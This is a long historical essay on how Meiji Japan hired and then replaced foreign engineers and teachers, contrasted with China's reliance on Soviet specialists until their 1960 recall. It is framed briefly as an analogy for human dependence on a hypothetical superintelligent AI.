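# Ending dependence on foreign experts: Meiji Japan, Maoist China and the comparison with superintelligent AI

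## Who were the foreign experts, and what would it mean to stop depending on them?

Meiji Japan (1868–1912) and the People's Republic of China in the 1950s both set out to industrialise quickly, lacked many of the skills to do it, and brought in foreigners who had them. Japan hired engineers, craftsmen and teachers, mostly from Europe and America, and replaced most of them with Japanese over some three decades. China relied on engineers and advisers from the Soviet Union and lost nearly all of them within weeks in 1960, when the Soviet government called them home. Both episodes bear on whether people who came to rely on superintelligent AI (a hypothetical system far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field) could later do without it.

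Until the 1850s Japan's military government, the Tokugawa shogunate, allowed the West only a small Dutch trading post at Nagasaki. In 1853 an American squadron under Commodore Matthew Perry steamed into the bay below Edo, now Tokyo, and demanded that Japan open its ports. The shogunate gave way the next year, and in 1858 it signed commercial treaties with five Western powers. These "unequal treaties" put foreign residents under the courts of their own consuls and fixed Japan's import duties at levels it could not change alone. In 1868 samurai from the south-western domains overthrew the shogunate in the name of the young Meiji emperor. Britain had beaten China in the Opium War of 1839–1842 and taken Hong Kong, and the new leaders feared that the same would happen to Japan without modern industry and a modern navy. They needed foreigners to build these things but had good reason not to leave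 them in charge.

China's Communist Party came to power in 1949, after a civil war, in a country with little modern industry. Much of that industry was in Manchuria, in the north-east, where Japan had built steelworks and mines during its occupation. The Soviet army stripped many of those plants after the Second World War. *Technology Transfer and Early Industrial Development* (Giorcelli and Li, 2026) cites a 50 to 100 per cent fall in Manchuria's steelmaking capacity by 1946. On 14 February 1950 the new government signed a treaty of alliance with the Soviet Union that promised military help and wide economic cooperation. Later that year Chinese troops entered the Korean War, and an American-led embargo cut China off from most Western machinery. That left the Soviet Union as the main source for the 156 Projects, the large industrial complexes that China built in the 1950s with Soviet designs,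 equipment and training.

### The hired foreigners in Japan

The Japanese term for these employees is *oyatoi gaikokujin*, "hired foreigner", which strictly means one in government service. Uemura (2008), in *Salaries of Oyatoi (Japan's Foreign Employees) in Early Meiji*, merged two published registers, removed duplicates and traced 2,936 individuals. Employers in Japan had hired 2,690 of them by 1890. Of these, 41.9 per cent were British, 15.4 per cent American, 12.4 per cent French, 9.3 per cent Chinese and 8.0 per cent German. The average length of service was about three years.

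"Expert" is a generous word for the group as a whole, and few of them were engineers. Skilled workers made up 36.9 per cent, teachers 21.7 per cent and engineers 14.1 per cent. Another 9 per cent held technical posts with titles too vague to classify. Uemura distinguishes engineers, who had systematic knowledge they could apply from one job to the next, from skilled workers, who had learned to perform particular stages of production well by watching and doing, and would have found it hard to write the skill down. The registers also include Chinese tea processors and cooks, and Filipino seamen and stokers on the steamers that served Japan's lighthouses.

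Private employers hired 38.9 per cent of them, so the count includes people the official term does not cover. Central government departments hired 45.6 per cent, and the army, the navy and local governments hired most of the rest. The Ministry of Public Works, which ran railways, telegraphs, mines and lighthouses between 1870 and 1885, was the largest single employer, with a quarter of the total. Nearly three in four of its foreigners were British. The army ministry drew almost nine in ten of its foreigners from France.

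For the Meiji period as a whole, 36.9 per cent is probably too high for skilled workers and 21.7 per cent too low for teachers, because the registers miss many later arrivals. Uemura compared the registers with the government's statistical yearbooks and found that the two agreed closely up to 1878 but diverged afterwards. Skilled workers dominated the early years, but by the early 1890s teachers made up more than 60 per cent of the foreigners in the yearbooks.

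### The Soviet specialists in China

Giorcelli and Li warn that there is no reliable total for China. The lowest figure cited, which they take from the Soviet foreign ministry, is 5,092 technical personnel working in China between 1952 and 1959. Zhang (2021), in *Foreign experts in the People's Republic of China*, gives 12,155 Soviet experts employed by June 1960, along with 821 East Germans. Much of the gap arises because the ministry counted only technical staff over eight years, while Zhang counts experts in the economy, culture, education and the armed forces over the whole period of the alliance.

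Two other counts are harder to reconcile with these. Bernstein's *向蘇聯學習的複雜性*, an essay on how China learned from the Soviet Union, puts about 10,000 Soviet specialists in China in 1953–1957 alone. That agrees with the ministry's 5,092 only if about half of them or more were not technical staff. *Article 59*, a commonprogram.science web page that compiles historians' findings, gives the highest total, 16,000 for 1949–1960, which includes advisers from Eastern Europe. Zhang's Soviet and East German figures add up to 12,976, so the other East European countries would have had to send the remaining 3,000 or so. A Soviet total somewhat above 10,000 looks the most defensible.

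These are all running totals, and far fewer specialists were in China at any one time. A series on the same web page for specialists in the economy, culture, health and science rises from 234 people in the last quarter of 1949 to 1,523 in early 1955. China had about 580 million people in 1953 and Japan about 35 million in the 1870s, so even by Uemura's incomplete count, Japan had hired three to four times as many foreigners per head as China had Soviet specialists.

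Zhang describes three ways the specialists came. Under a March 1950 agreement, advisers went to the central government's commissions, technical experts to factories and design offices, and professors and doctors to universities and hospitals. A second group came under separate technical assistance agreements, through the Soviet trade office in China. The rest came for single jobs, such as fighting an epidemic or a plague of insects, or surveying forests from the air. Teaching mattered here too. Bernstein places 403 Soviet specialists in 28 ministries and similar bodies in early 1954, and the education ministry had 127 of them, more than any other.

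A small group of experts could do a lot of work. Li (2022), in *Technical Assistance of the Soviet Specialists to China on Urban Planning*, counts just over forty Soviet specialists in city planning and closely related fields over ten years, who stayed between six months and three years. One of them, A. S. Mukhin, worked almost alone from April 1952 to October 1953 and prepared planning reports for seven cities, including Beijing and Shanghai.

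After 1949, China kept on Japanese engineers in Manchuria, who could repair the machinery Japan had left behind. Soviet technicians began replacing them in late 1951, and by 1953 most of the Japanese had gone home. China was no less dependent on foreign experts than before.

### Four levels of independence

What local people can do with a technology without foreign experts is therefore a better test of independence than whether the experts have been sent home. There are four levels: operating the technology, repairing it, copying it, and designing something new. A railway illustrates the differences.

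- **Operating** means driving the trains. Drivers, signalmen and station staff can keep to a timetable without knowing why the engineers chose this gradient or that signal spacing. If an axle cracks, they have to send for someone.
- **Repairing** takes a workshop whose staff can find the fault, make or fit a new part, and judge whether the mended axle is safe at full speed.
- **Copying** means building another line to the same pattern, with the same track, the same rolling stock and bridges from the same drawings. It works as long as the new ground resembles the old. On a softer riverbed the builders must change the drawings, and someone who has only copied them does not know which dimensions are safe to change.
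- **Designing** means planning a line for conditions that no existing drawing covers: calculating the loads, choosing the route, and knowing when the standard bridge will fail.

None of these levels requires a country to make everything itself. A railway can buy its locomotives abroad and still need no foreign engineers. Because the levels concern people, it helps to separate equipment transfer (the supply of machines, plants and blueprints) from know-how transfer (training local people to run, repair and improve what they have received).

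Japan's technical hiring seems to have shifted from skilled workers to engineers. Skilled workers were the largest technical group until about 1880, and engineers overtook them in 1883. Uemura provisionally suggests that newly imported machines first needed people to install them, run them and replace broken parts, and that once Japanese workers had learned those skills, employers wanted engineers with the wider knowledge to choose and introduce more advanced machines. The surviving registers become sparser in the same years, so the exact date when engineers overtook skilled workers may reflect gaps in the records, but the sequence is still plausible.

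Foreign experts can also speed up work that local engineers are able to do themselves. The CIA's *Economic Developments in China Aided by Soviet Advisers, 1949-1952* credits Soviet experts with helping to repair more than 10,000 kilometres of Chinese railway in the three years to October 1952. Chinese engineers expected repairs to a damaged bridge over the Huai River to take six months, but with Soviet specialists on site the work took sixty days. By their own estimate, the Chinese engineers could have repaired the bridge without the specialists, but it would have taken four months longer. This is only one anecdote, and probably a favourable one.

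The gap between copying and designing is easier to overlook, because a factory that can only copy still produces goods. 张, 张 and 姚 (2004), in *苏联技术向中国转移的特点及其影响*, a study of Soviet technology in China, describe the Jiefang truck from the First Automobile Works in Changchun, a slightly altered Soviet model with a 1940s design. More than twenty other Chinese factories copied it, and the Changchun works kept it in production, almost unchanged, for about thirty years, until a successor entered mass production in January 1987. For most of that time China had no Soviet engineers in its truck plants, and it kept making trucks. 张 and colleagues blame the lack of new designs on political upheaval, the loss of contact with more advanced producers, and a planning system that gave factories little reason to develop new products, so lack of skill was only part of the problem.

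### Who chose the timing

Japan ended its dependence by planned replacement, training successors first and dismissing the foreigners afterwards. Most hired foreigners worked on contracts of two or three years, which the Japanese employer could renew if no trained Japanese was ready. Misjudging readiness therefore usually cost the employer another term of a foreigner's salary. China suffered a sudden withdrawal when the supplier recalled its experts in July 1960, whether or not successors were ready. A Chinese factory manager with a half-built plant could not keep them by extending a contract.

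The formal difference was smaller. Chinese ministries employed the Soviet specialists, and China bore much of the expense. 张 and colleagues list wages, housing and travel among the costs China covered, and according to commonprogram.science it also paid the Soviet government between 1,500 and 3,000 roubles a month for each specialist. These arrangements did not give China control over who stayed. In June 1953 its premier, Zhou Enlai, agreed that the Soviet embassy should take full charge of appointing and placing the advisers for new projects. The specialists still served the Soviet state, while most of the foreigners Japan hired had signed on as individuals and came from several countries.

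Both cases had exceptions. The last of the main groups of Soviet city planners had finished its work and gone home by May 1959, so Li finds that the recall did planning little harm. Zhang counts 418 Soviet experts still in China at the end of 1960. In most of industry, however, the date of departure did not depend on how far the training had progressed.

| | Meiji Japan | People's Republic of China |
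|---|---|---|
| Dates | Mostly the 1860s to the 1890s | 1949 to 1960 |
| Numbers | Uemura traced 2,690 people hired by 1890, an undercount for the 1880s | 5,092 technical personnel in 1952–1959, in the Soviet figures that Giorcelli and Li report; 12,155 experts of all kinds by June 1960, according to Zhang |
| Who paid | Japanese government bodies and private employers | The Chinese state, for at least wages, housing and travel, according to 张 and colleagues |
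| Who could dismiss whom | The Japanese employer could let a contract lapse | Moscow could recall its specialists, and China could not keep them |
| Who ended it | Japanese employers, post by post | The Soviet government, in July 1960 |

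## How did Meiji Japan keep its hired foreigners under Japanese direction?

A Japanese employer's right to let a contract lapse was of little use if only the foreigner understood the work. Someone in that position can acquire de facto authority, the power to decide in practice without the formal right. Meiji officials learned to guard against this partly through bad appointments. *Japanese Engineering and Scotland* (Araki, 2007) describes how the government at first lost time and money on unsuitable foreigners, whom it could hardly dismiss without trouble from the countries that had signed the unequal treaties. In 1870 the foreign ministry sent every department *Instructions for the Hiring of Foreigners*, which covered how to investigate candidates and write terms of employment and dismissal. More directives followed.

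### Contracts, superiors and wages

In May 1869, the Edinburgh engineering firm D. & T. Stevenson recruited three Scottish lighthouse keepers for Japan, and its letterbooks record the terms they were offered. A keeper would receive $100 a month, half pay from his engagement until he landed, £50 for his outfit, a second-class passage and a free house. He would be "under orders of the authority at Japan" and could take no other work. He had to commit to at least five years, but the Japanese could release him after the first if they no longer needed him, provided they paid his family's fare home. If they dismissed him for misconduct, he had to pay the fare himself.

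Government contracts usually ran for two to five years, according to Araki, and ministries did not renew them automatically. In 1874 the finance ministry planned to let go of George Williams, an American tax and customs adviser paid $10,000 a year. But it was revising its tax laws and concluded that losing him would be a hindrance. It kept him for one more year but let his assistant Samuel Williams's contract expire, according to Ericson in *Western "Money Doctors" in Early Meiji Japan*.

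The foreigners answered to Japanese officials, some of whom knew the work. Yamao Yōzō, the main force behind the Ministry of Public Works, had served an apprenticeship in a Glasgow shipyard and taken classes after work. Inoue Masaru, who took charge of the railways in 1871, had studied railways and mining at University College London. Both belonged to the "Chōshū Five", samurai from the Chōshū domain who secretly left for Britain in 1863, when leaving Japan was still a crime. Officials like these could question a foreign engineer's estimate as well as translate it. Others held their posts only because they could talk to the foreigners, and Kashihara notes in *Meiji Modernizers* that they had no role left once the railway had fewer Western experts.

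Japan also paid the hired foreigners' wages, so no foreign government had a claim on them as their paymaster, although Japan had to borrow abroad for its first railway. Most of those in government service earned between $100 and $700 a month, when Iwakura Tomomi, one of the highest officials in the state, earned $600. At least ten earned more than any Japanese official. Thomas Kinder, the director of the mint, received $1,045, and William Cargill, the director of railways, received $2,000. William Elliot Griffis, an American who had been a hired foreigner himself, wrote that Japan gave such people "liberal wages" but "not a shred of power". The expense gave ministries a strong reason to end contracts early.

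The Western countries that supplied most of the hired foreigners were also rivals for influence in Japan. This gave the government some protection against any one of them, but the protection was weaker within individual fields than across the state as a whole. Borriello observes in *The oyatoi gaikokujin (御雇い外国人) and the Modernization of the Educational System* that people of one nationality tended to cluster in one line of work, except at the University of Tokyo. A quarrel with Britain would have left the army with its French instructors, but the railway might have lost most of its engineers, who were British. Ministries could still switch to hiring from another country. The finance ministry employed seven Frenchmen in 1872 and none in 1874, and it hired its first German in 1875.

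Neither side expected the foreigners to settle, and contracts commonly provided for the journey home. A few stayed anyway. John Diack, a Scottish engineer who helped survey Japan's first railway, lived there until he died in 1900, and Alexander von Siebold, a German interpreter and adviser, worked for the Japanese government over four decades.

### Three disputes

In 1867 the shogunate accepted an American proposal to finance and build a railway from Tokyo to Yokohama, which Japan could later buy for one and a half times its cost. The Meiji government refused to honour the agreement and, after a year of American objections, cancelled it in February 1869. It wanted a railway that it owned. The following month Richard Henry Brunton, the Scottish chief engineer of Japan's lighthouses, advised the government to build the line itself with treasury money and, if that ran short, a foreign loan.

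Sir Harry Parkes, the British minister in Japan, recommended Horatio Nelson Lay, a former head of China's customs service, to raise the loan. In December 1869 Lay agreed to raise £1 million, on which Japan would pay 12 per cent interest. Two further agreements, which he drafted himself, allowed him to buy the equipment and appoint the engineers. The Japanese expected a discreet private loan, but Lay advertised it in *The Times*, raised the money on the London stock exchange at 9 per cent and planned to keep the difference, £30,000 a year on the full sum. The government withdrew his contract in June 1870. Black, in *Railways*, gives the 3 per cent margin as the reason.

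Japan still needed someone like Lay after dismissing him, so it turned to the Oriental Bank, which was also British. The bank settled his dismissal that November and took over both the loan and the hiring of staff. It put Cargill, one of its employees, in charge of the railway project. When the bank called him back to London in 1871, the Japanese government asked to keep him and hired him directly for five years. Araki found that Cargill had no formal contract, and thinks the bank probably dictated his terms. Two of the engineers Lay had appointed went home in anger at his dismissal. The others stayed, and the line opened in October 1872.

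The dispute at the Osaka Mint was over who gave orders. Endō Kinsuke, another of the Chōshū Five, became a manager there in 1870, while Kinder directed the foreign staff. Kashihara writes that the relationship between the foreign specialists and the Japanese officials was not always well defined, which made Endō's life hard. In August 1874, shortly before leaving the mint, Endō ended the contracts of many of the Westerners. Japanese engineers had quickly mastered the processes, and Japanese staff took over most of the work. Because Endō had trained replacements as well as a dispute over authority, the episode does not show whether he would have dismissed men the mint still needed.

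Brunton was harder to control, because he had the British government's support. When he sailed in 1868, the Stevensons told him to report first to the British authorities in Japan and to take their advice on dealing with the Japanese government. Parkes supported him throughout his eight years in Japan. When Brunton had no ship for surveying the lighthouse sites, Parkes persuaded the British admiral to lend him one. In his memoir, published after his death, Brunton complains at length about the Japanese officials above him. Griffis made his remark about wages and power in an introduction to that memoir.

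Brunton's superiors could bypass him. Colin McVean, one of his two assistants, was about as experienced as Brunton and resented how he was treated. According to Izumida's *Colin Alexander McVean and the Meiji Japan's Public Works*, McVean decided to resign in August 1869 after an injury on a building site, and addressed his letter to both Brunton and Ueno Kagenori, the department's Japanese head. Two years later the Ministry of Public Works hired McVean back to run its new survey, at twice the pay the Stevensons recorded for his lighthouse post.

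The lighthouse officials also reduced the British government's part in the work. The Board of Trade, a British ministry, had handled all their dealings with the Stevensons until September 1871, when the officials wrote to the firm that they wished "no longer to cause trouble to the English government" and asked it to act for them directly. By the next spring they were asking for lower fees. Brunton kept his post despite his quarrels while Japan still needed a chief engineer, but Parkes's support did not make it permanent. His employment ended in March 1876, after he had completed 27 lighthouses, and the government gave him ¥2,000 in recognition of his work.

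### Foreigners outside Japanese law

Parkes could intervene so freely because of extraterritoriality, the treaty rule that foreigners answered to their own consuls. A Japanese ministry that wanted to prosecute a British engineer, or sue him for breaking his contract, had to take the case to a British official. It could stop his wages, but he could complain to his consul, which could turn a private dispute into a diplomatic one.

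One of the first Scottish keepers, James Macintosh, was violent and abusive towards his Japanese trainees. Japanese officials complained in writing, and the lighthouse service dismissed him in 1871, about two years into his contract. No Japanese court could have tried him for assault. Under the 1869 terms, the service could do no more on its own authority than dismiss him and leave him to pay his own fare home. The wording of contracts therefore mattered more, because misconduct clauses had to provide some of the control over foreign employees that Japanese law could not.

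Foreign advisers helped end the system. Siebold assisted the Japanese ambassador Aoki Shūzō in London with the treaty of 1894, in which Britain agreed to give up extraterritoriality in 1899. George Williams raised Japan's lack of control over its own tariff with President Ulysses S. Grant, and Ericson credits him with a supporting part in the United States' 1878 agreement to revise the tariff. But by 1893 the finance ministry had no foreign employees left and most other ministries had few, so Japan had to manage nearly all its hired foreigners without full legal authority over them.

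### When advice shaped the decision

Alexander Shand, a Scottish banker, advised the finance ministry from 1872 to 1877 and taught many of Japan's first modern bankers, but Japanese officials made the decisions. In 1876 the ministry proposed to let the national banks issue notes that holders could not exchange for gold or silver. Shand objected in writing, warning of inflation and recommending a central bank as the only issuer. Tokunō Ryōsuke, the head of his bureau, overruled him. The government was converting the hereditary stipends of the samurai into bonds, and it wanted former samurai to use those bonds as capital for new banks. The inflation Shand had warned of came, and Japan founded a central bank in 1882, on a Belgian model.

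An adviser who drafts a constitution or a legal code has a different kind of influence, because the draft determines which questions officials debate. Hermann Roesler, a German jurist, came to Japan in 1878 to advise the foreign ministry. In 1881 the government split over the constitution. Ōkuma Shigenobu wanted cabinets that depended on a parliamentary majority, as in Britain, while Iwakura and the official Inoue Kowashi wanted ministers to answer to the emperor, as in Prussia. Roesler supplied much of Inoue's legal argument. Ōkuma lost his post that October. Itō Hirobumi, who would lead the drafting, then spent over a year in Europe, where he consulted two other jurists, Rudolf von Gneist in Berlin and Lorenz von Stein in Vienna.

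Roesler wrote a complete draft in 1887, and the constitution of 1889 follows it at many points. He had objected to an opening article on an imperial line "unbroken for ages eternal", but the Japanese drafters kept it. They had chosen the Prussian model for their own reasons, chiefly to keep ministers independent of parliament. Roesler had great influence within that model, and after Ōkuma's fall hardly anyone in the government argued against him for the British one.

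Japan replaced a civil code largely drafted by Gustave Boissonade, a law professor from Paris, even after enacting it. Boissonade arrived in 1873 and wrote the criminal code that took effect in 1882. He then spent about a decade on the civil code, leaving family and inheritance law to Japanese drafters. The treaty powers would not give up their consular courts until Japan had laws they recognised, so the government hurried to enact the code in 1890, to take effect in 1893. Conservatives attacked it as a threat to loyalty and filial piety, and lawyers trained in English law joined them. In 1892 the new parliament voted to postpone it, along with a commercial code that Roesler had drafted. Three Japanese jurists then wrote a replacement, which came into force in 1898. They drew heavily on German drafts but kept a good deal of Boissonade's French material.

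In 1887 Boissonade also opposed the foreign minister, Inoue Kaoru, who was prepared to seat foreign judges in Japanese courts in return for an end to extraterritoriality. Boissonade warned that the deal would leave Japan worse off than before. His opinion leaked, and the outcry helped to defeat the plan.

The army chose a German model before it hired a German adviser. It had learned from French instructors, but it created a general staff on Prussian lines in 1878, and Major Jakob Meckel arrived to teach at its staff college in 1885. Over three years he trained staff officers and advised on turning an army of regional garrisons into divisions that could fight abroad, a change the army made in 1888. Katsura Tarō, who had studied in Germany, and other officers already wanted such reforms, and several generals who opposed them left active service. Meckel's advice strengthened the reformers in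 this dispute among Japanese officers, but it is uncertain how far they would have got without him.

Historians differ over how much weight to give this kind of influence. The title of Hazel Jones's 1980 history of the hired foreigners, *Live Machines*, captures the employers' attitude. They wanted a foreigner's skill for a fixed period and did not mean to share authority with him. Jones saw the 1870 *Instructions* as evidence that officials had "sound, critical judgement of foreign persons and things". Johannes Siemes's *Hermann Roesler and the Making of the Meiji State* (1968) gives Roesler a far larger role in making the constitution than that attitude would suggest. Araki also finds that foreigners influenced policy as well as technique. In her account, Brunton's 1869 report became the basis of the government's railway policy, including the rule that Japan should own and manage the line.

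Accounts differ on who deserves credit for the Ministry of Public Works. Black says the government founded it on the advice of Edmund Morel, the railway's first chief engineer. Kashihara credits Yamao, who wanted a body that could pursue modernisation away from political quarrels over its cost. Both men may have argued for the ministry, but only Yamao could push the proposal through the government.

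Jones's view fits the formal chain of command well, but it fits less well where no Japanese official could judge the advice. British engineers recommended a railway gauge of 1,067 millimetres, which was narrower than the British standard and already used in colonies with light traffic. In 1870 almost no one in the Japanese government could have disputed this on engineering grounds. By the time the state nationalised the main private lines in 1906, its network of 7,150 kilometres mostly used that gauge. In the mid-1930s, Japanese engineers planned a faster line from Tokyo to Kyushu on the wider standard gauge, which meant building a separate railway.

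## How did Japan train replacements, and how far did the replacement go?

To train people who could check a British engineer's calculations, the government sent students abroad, put Japanese to work beside foreigners, and opened technical schools at home. Many of the engineers who replaced foreigners had first studied under them in Japan and then finished their training in Europe.

### Students abroad

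The shogunate ended its ban on foreign travel in 1866. Over the next few years domains, ministries and wealthy families sent students to Europe and America with little coordination. Many arrived knowing too little of the language or mathematics to follow a course. At the end of 1873 the government recalled most of the students it was paying for. From 1875 the education ministry sent only a few at a time and chose them by examination. Furuichi Kōi, one of the first eleven, studied engineering in Paris and in 1886 became the first head of the Imperial University's College of Engineering.

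Officials also went abroad to learn. The Iwakura Mission, a party of senior ministers and their staff, toured America and Europe until September 1873. It failed to get the unequal treaties revised, but Kashihara (2018) points out that it was also meant for study. Commissioners from the ministries studied Western institutions in their own fields and brought home what they had learned. They still couldn't do technical work such as designing a bridge, but they had some idea of what to ask a foreign adviser.

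Other Japanese trained in foreign shipyards and factories, and they are the hardest to count. Araki compiled a list of Japanese students in Scotland from university registers and other sources, and thinks there may have been many more, because few of the companies that trained them left any records.

### Learning from foreigners at work

Most trainees stayed in Japan and learned in workshops, on building sites, or in schools attached to them. The training did not always go well. At Yokosuka, on the coast south of Tokyo, French engineers under François-Léonce Verny began building a naval dockyard for the shogunate in 1865. Verny expected Japanese staff to replace his own eventually, and his plan included a school. Future technicians would work in the dockyard in the morning and study drafting in the afternoon, and future engineers would study French, mathematics and science.

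His plan also required Japanese craftsmen to follow French instructions completely and never offer opinions. Some found this humiliating and left, according to *Introducing a French Technological System* (1999), a history of the dockyard's early years. None of the first engineering students became a naval engineer. Most became interpreters or managers, which was useful to the dockyard but did not help it replace its foreign shipbuilders. The Meiji government closed the school to save money, then reopened it in 1870.

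The second group did better. Tatsumi Hajime, a samurai's son, entered in 1870 at age 13. His notes on one French instructor's lectures run to several thousand pages. In 1877 the dockyard sent him and his classmates to the French school of naval engineering at Cherbourg. He returned in 1881 and worked in Japan's naval yards until 1903.

But the navy had not waited for Tatsumi's class. When it took over the dockyard in the early 1870s, more than thirty French experts worked there, and its officials thought five or six would be enough. By 1876 it had discharged all the French, including Verny. After 1878 the dockyard hired a growing number of British engineers, and ten years after the last Frenchman left, the navy invited Louis-Émile Bertin, a leading French naval designer who had taught Tatsumi, to design new warships. Yokosuka's graduates put their training to use as his assistants, but the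 navy had dismissed its foreign engineers before it had Japanese who could design a large modern warship. It could recover from this mistake because it could hire other foreigners.

### The Imperial College of Engineering

The Ministry of Public Works planned its training more carefully. According to Hayashi (1990), in *Traffic and Transport Technology*, the engineer Edmund Morel wanted such a ministry to also train Japanese experts. The ministry set up an engineering board for this purpose in 1871. Morel died that November. The board's school opened in 1873 and took the name Imperial College of Engineering in 1877.

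Its first principal was Henry Dyer, a Scottish engineer in his mid-twenties who had just graduated from the University of Glasgow. He had once attended the same evening classes in the city as Yamao Yōzō. Dyer's course took six years:

- For the first two years, students stayed at the college and studied English, mathematics, science and drawing.
- In the third and fourth years they specialised. They spent half of each year in class and the other half doing practical work in their chosen field.
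- They spent the last two years entirely on practical work, mostly in the ministry's own railways, mines, telegraphs and workshops, and wrote a thesis.

Students could choose from civil engineering, mechanical engineering, telegraphy, architecture, practical chemistry, mining and metallurgy. These subjects closely matched the ministry's departments. British instructors taught in English, and students wrote their theses in English too. This made the teaching harder to follow, but graduates could read foreign engineering journals without waiting for a translation.

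Britain trained most of its engineers by apprenticeship, with little university teaching, while France's elite schools heavily emphasised mathematics. Araki credits Scotland's universities for Dyer's combination of theory and practice. She argues that they valued both and so produced the kind of engineer a developing country needed. Her thesis is about Scotland's contribution, so she may give it too much credit. The ministry also had practical reasons to favour such a course, since it owned the works where students trained and needed people who could take charge of them.

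The ministry paid for the early students, who in return had to serve it for seven years. Anyone who left for a private company owed a penalty of 700 yen, though the ministry did not always collect it. The first 23 students graduated in 1879. By 1886, when the college merged into the Imperial University, it had admitted 493 students and graduated 211, and another 100 finished their degrees at the university. These figures come from *Seeking employment during Japan's early industrialisation* (Wada, 2024), a study of what happened to the graduates. About a third of those admitted are not counted as graduates of either institution.

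The numbers were small, but Japan had few other engineers. Wada cites a count by the economic historian Uchida Hoshimi, who found only 86 Japanese engineers at work in 1880, all in public service. A graduating class of 23 was therefore equal to more than a quarter of the profession. The 86 included men who had learned from hired foreigners or studied abroad before Japan had technical schools.

The college also had to replace its own foreign teachers, or the ministry would have had to keep hiring foreigners to train Japanese engineers. In 1880 it sent 11 of the first 23 graduates to Britain. Shida Rinzaburō, who had studied telegraphy in Tokyo under William Ayrton, went to Glasgow to work with the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, and returned to teach and research electricity. Tatsuno Kingo studied architecture in London and in 1884 took over the professorship of his former teacher,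 Josiah Conder. Dyer had left in 1882.

Training below the level of engineer came later and was weaker. The education ministry opened a school for manufacturing skills in 1874 but closed it within three years because it offered little more than simple practice. The ministry opened a lasting vocational school in Tokyo only in 1881. Meanwhile, factories depended on foremen who had learned their trades in the traditional way, and many of the new engineers later found them difficult to work with.

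### What a replacement saved

Uemura calculates that the Ministry of Public Works paid its Western employees an average of 187 yen a month. (The silver yen and the silver dollar were worth about the same.) A new graduate of the college earned at most 30 yen, so the ministry could employ six graduates for one Westerner's pay. If one graduate could do a Westerner's job, the ministry saved 1,884 yen a year, and if the job took three graduates, it still saved 1,164 yen.

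This comparison is slightly too favorable to the graduates. The Western average includes many skilled workers, whom an engineering graduate would not have replaced, and a chief engineer cost far more than 187 yen and needed a successor with years of experience. The graduates' starting pay was also low by Japanese standards. University of Tokyo graduates started at 50 yen in government service. According to one graduate, Yamao limited his own college's graduates to 30 yen because he thought large sums would harm young men. Wada suggests Yamao may also have wanted low government pay to push them into private industry.

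The ministry could not have saved much by offering foreigners less. *Foreign Engineers Employed by Meiji Japanese Government [OYATOI]* (2020) compares Japan with British India, which paid ordinary government engineers the equivalent of 300 to 500 yen a month, two or three times what they could earn at home, and still could not attract enough of them. Japan was recruiting from the same people for work just as far away.

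Employing foreigners had other costs as well. In March 1879, the ministry asked to move 775 yen within its budget to send home a foreigner whose contract it had ended early. That sum would have paid a new graduate for more than two years.

Foreign salaries also became more expensive when Japan's paper money lost value, as Shand had warned it would. On top of the national banks' notes, the government had printed heavily to pay for suppressing the Satsuma Rebellion of 1877. Foreigners expected to be paid in silver, while Japanese officials were paid in paper. By 1881 a silver yen cost about 1.7 paper yen, so a salary of 187 silver yen cost the ministry nearly 320 in paper, more than ten times a graduate's pay. The study *松方財政期の正貨予算* (2025) describes how the government began that year to budget its silver and gold payments separately to limit them, and continued until paper and silver were equal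 in value again. The railways' strictest cuts in foreign staff also began in 1881, which suggests that the exchange rate was part of the reason, although the first graduates were also available by then.

The salaries of hired foreigners cannot have taken 33.7 per cent of the national budget in 1874, as popular accounts often claim. Revenue that year was 73.4 million yen in the government's accounts, and 33.7 per cent of that is about 24.7 million. Uemura's total for all the foreigners he traced, in public and private employment from the 1860s to 1890, is only 19.8 million. His registers are fairly complete for 1874, so gaps in the records cannot explain the difference.

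A rough estimate for 1874 is much lower. About 520 foreigners worked for the government that year. At Uemura's average of 209 yen a month for government employees, their salaries would have come to 1.3 million yen, a little under 2 per cent of revenue. Some versions of the claim put the salaries at 2.27 million yen, which would still be only 3 per cent.

A claim about the national budget should use the revenue or spending of the whole central government as its denominator. The figure of 33.7 per cent may originally have been a share of one ministry's budget, most likely that of Public Works, the largest employer of foreign experts. A ministry's own budget is also a better measure of its incentive to replace them. Public Works paid their salaries from the same budget as rails and telegraph wire, so the expense was a far greater burden on its officials than the national figure suggests.

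### The railways

The railways went through the whole process of replacement, from almost complete reliance on foreigners to locomotives of Japanese design. When the first line opened in 1872, British staff drove the trains, planned the services and ran the workshops. The number of foreign staff peaked at 119 in June 1874. Black writes that the number then fell, especially once the government's policy of cutting foreign staff took effect in 1881.

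Driving was the first job that Japanese railway workers took over. They had worked as firemen alongside British drivers, and could watch them handle the engine every day. The first Japanese driver started in 1879, according to Japan Journal's *From Steam to MagLev*. Seven years after the line opened was a long time to wait for a job that did not require a degree, but the railway had reason to be careful because a driver's mistake could kill passengers and wreck an imported engine.

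The next test was a line over the hills from Kyoto to Ōtsu, built between 1878 and 1880, with a tunnel of about 665 metres under Osakayama. Japan Journal describes the tunnel as entirely the work of Japanese engineers, but dates it to 1890, ten years too late. Black, relying on an engineering paper from 1881, says that a British engineer, T. R. Shervinton, designed and built it.

Hayashi's account largely reconciles these versions. Inoue Masaru, the Japanese head of the railways, used foreigners as advisers and as designers of bridges and tunnels, but only Japanese for the construction. Miners from the Ikuno silver mine dug the tunnel. So Shervinton probably deserves credit for the design, and the Japanese engineers and miners for building it. Shervinton had also helped prepare the engineers, as one of the teachers at a small railway school that Inoue opened in Osaka in 1877.

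Japan could build such a tunnel so soon partly because its miners already knew how to dig through rock and its castle builders knew how to support earth and stone. British engineers in Japan also found the local standard of surveying high. The main skill Japanese engineers lacked was designing large structures by Western methods, which they learned over the next two decades. In 1893 the railway opened a very steep line over the Usui Pass, with a toothed rail to help the engines climb. A British engineer, C. A. W. Pownall, directed the project, but Japanese engineers designed and built its 26 tunnels. By 1902 they had completed the Sasago tunnel, west of Tokyo, which was seven times as long as the one at Osakayama.

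Foreigners held some railway office jobs for longer than they drove the engines. W. F. Page, a British traffic manager, drew up the timetables from 1874 until he left in 1900, when he earned 720 yen a month, compared with the prime minister's 800. Japanese railwaymen told a story for decades that Page locked himself in his office to plan the trains, until a colleague found his diagrams in an unlocked drawer and saw that he had simply plotted distance against time. The story may well be a legend, since most hired foreigners shared their methods freely. Japanese staff had probably learned to plan timetables by the mid-1890s, several years before Page left.

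### Graduates without posts

Wada finds that many of the college's graduates struggled to get work, even though the country had only 86 Japanese engineers in 1880. The ministry had foreseen some of this. In October 1875, it arranged to keep engineers on call during slack periods, with routine office work in the meantime. But it suffered budget cuts before the first class graduated. From 1878 it paid for only a few outstanding students each year, and in May 1882 it released the students it had already paid for from their required seven years of service because it could no longer promise them posts.

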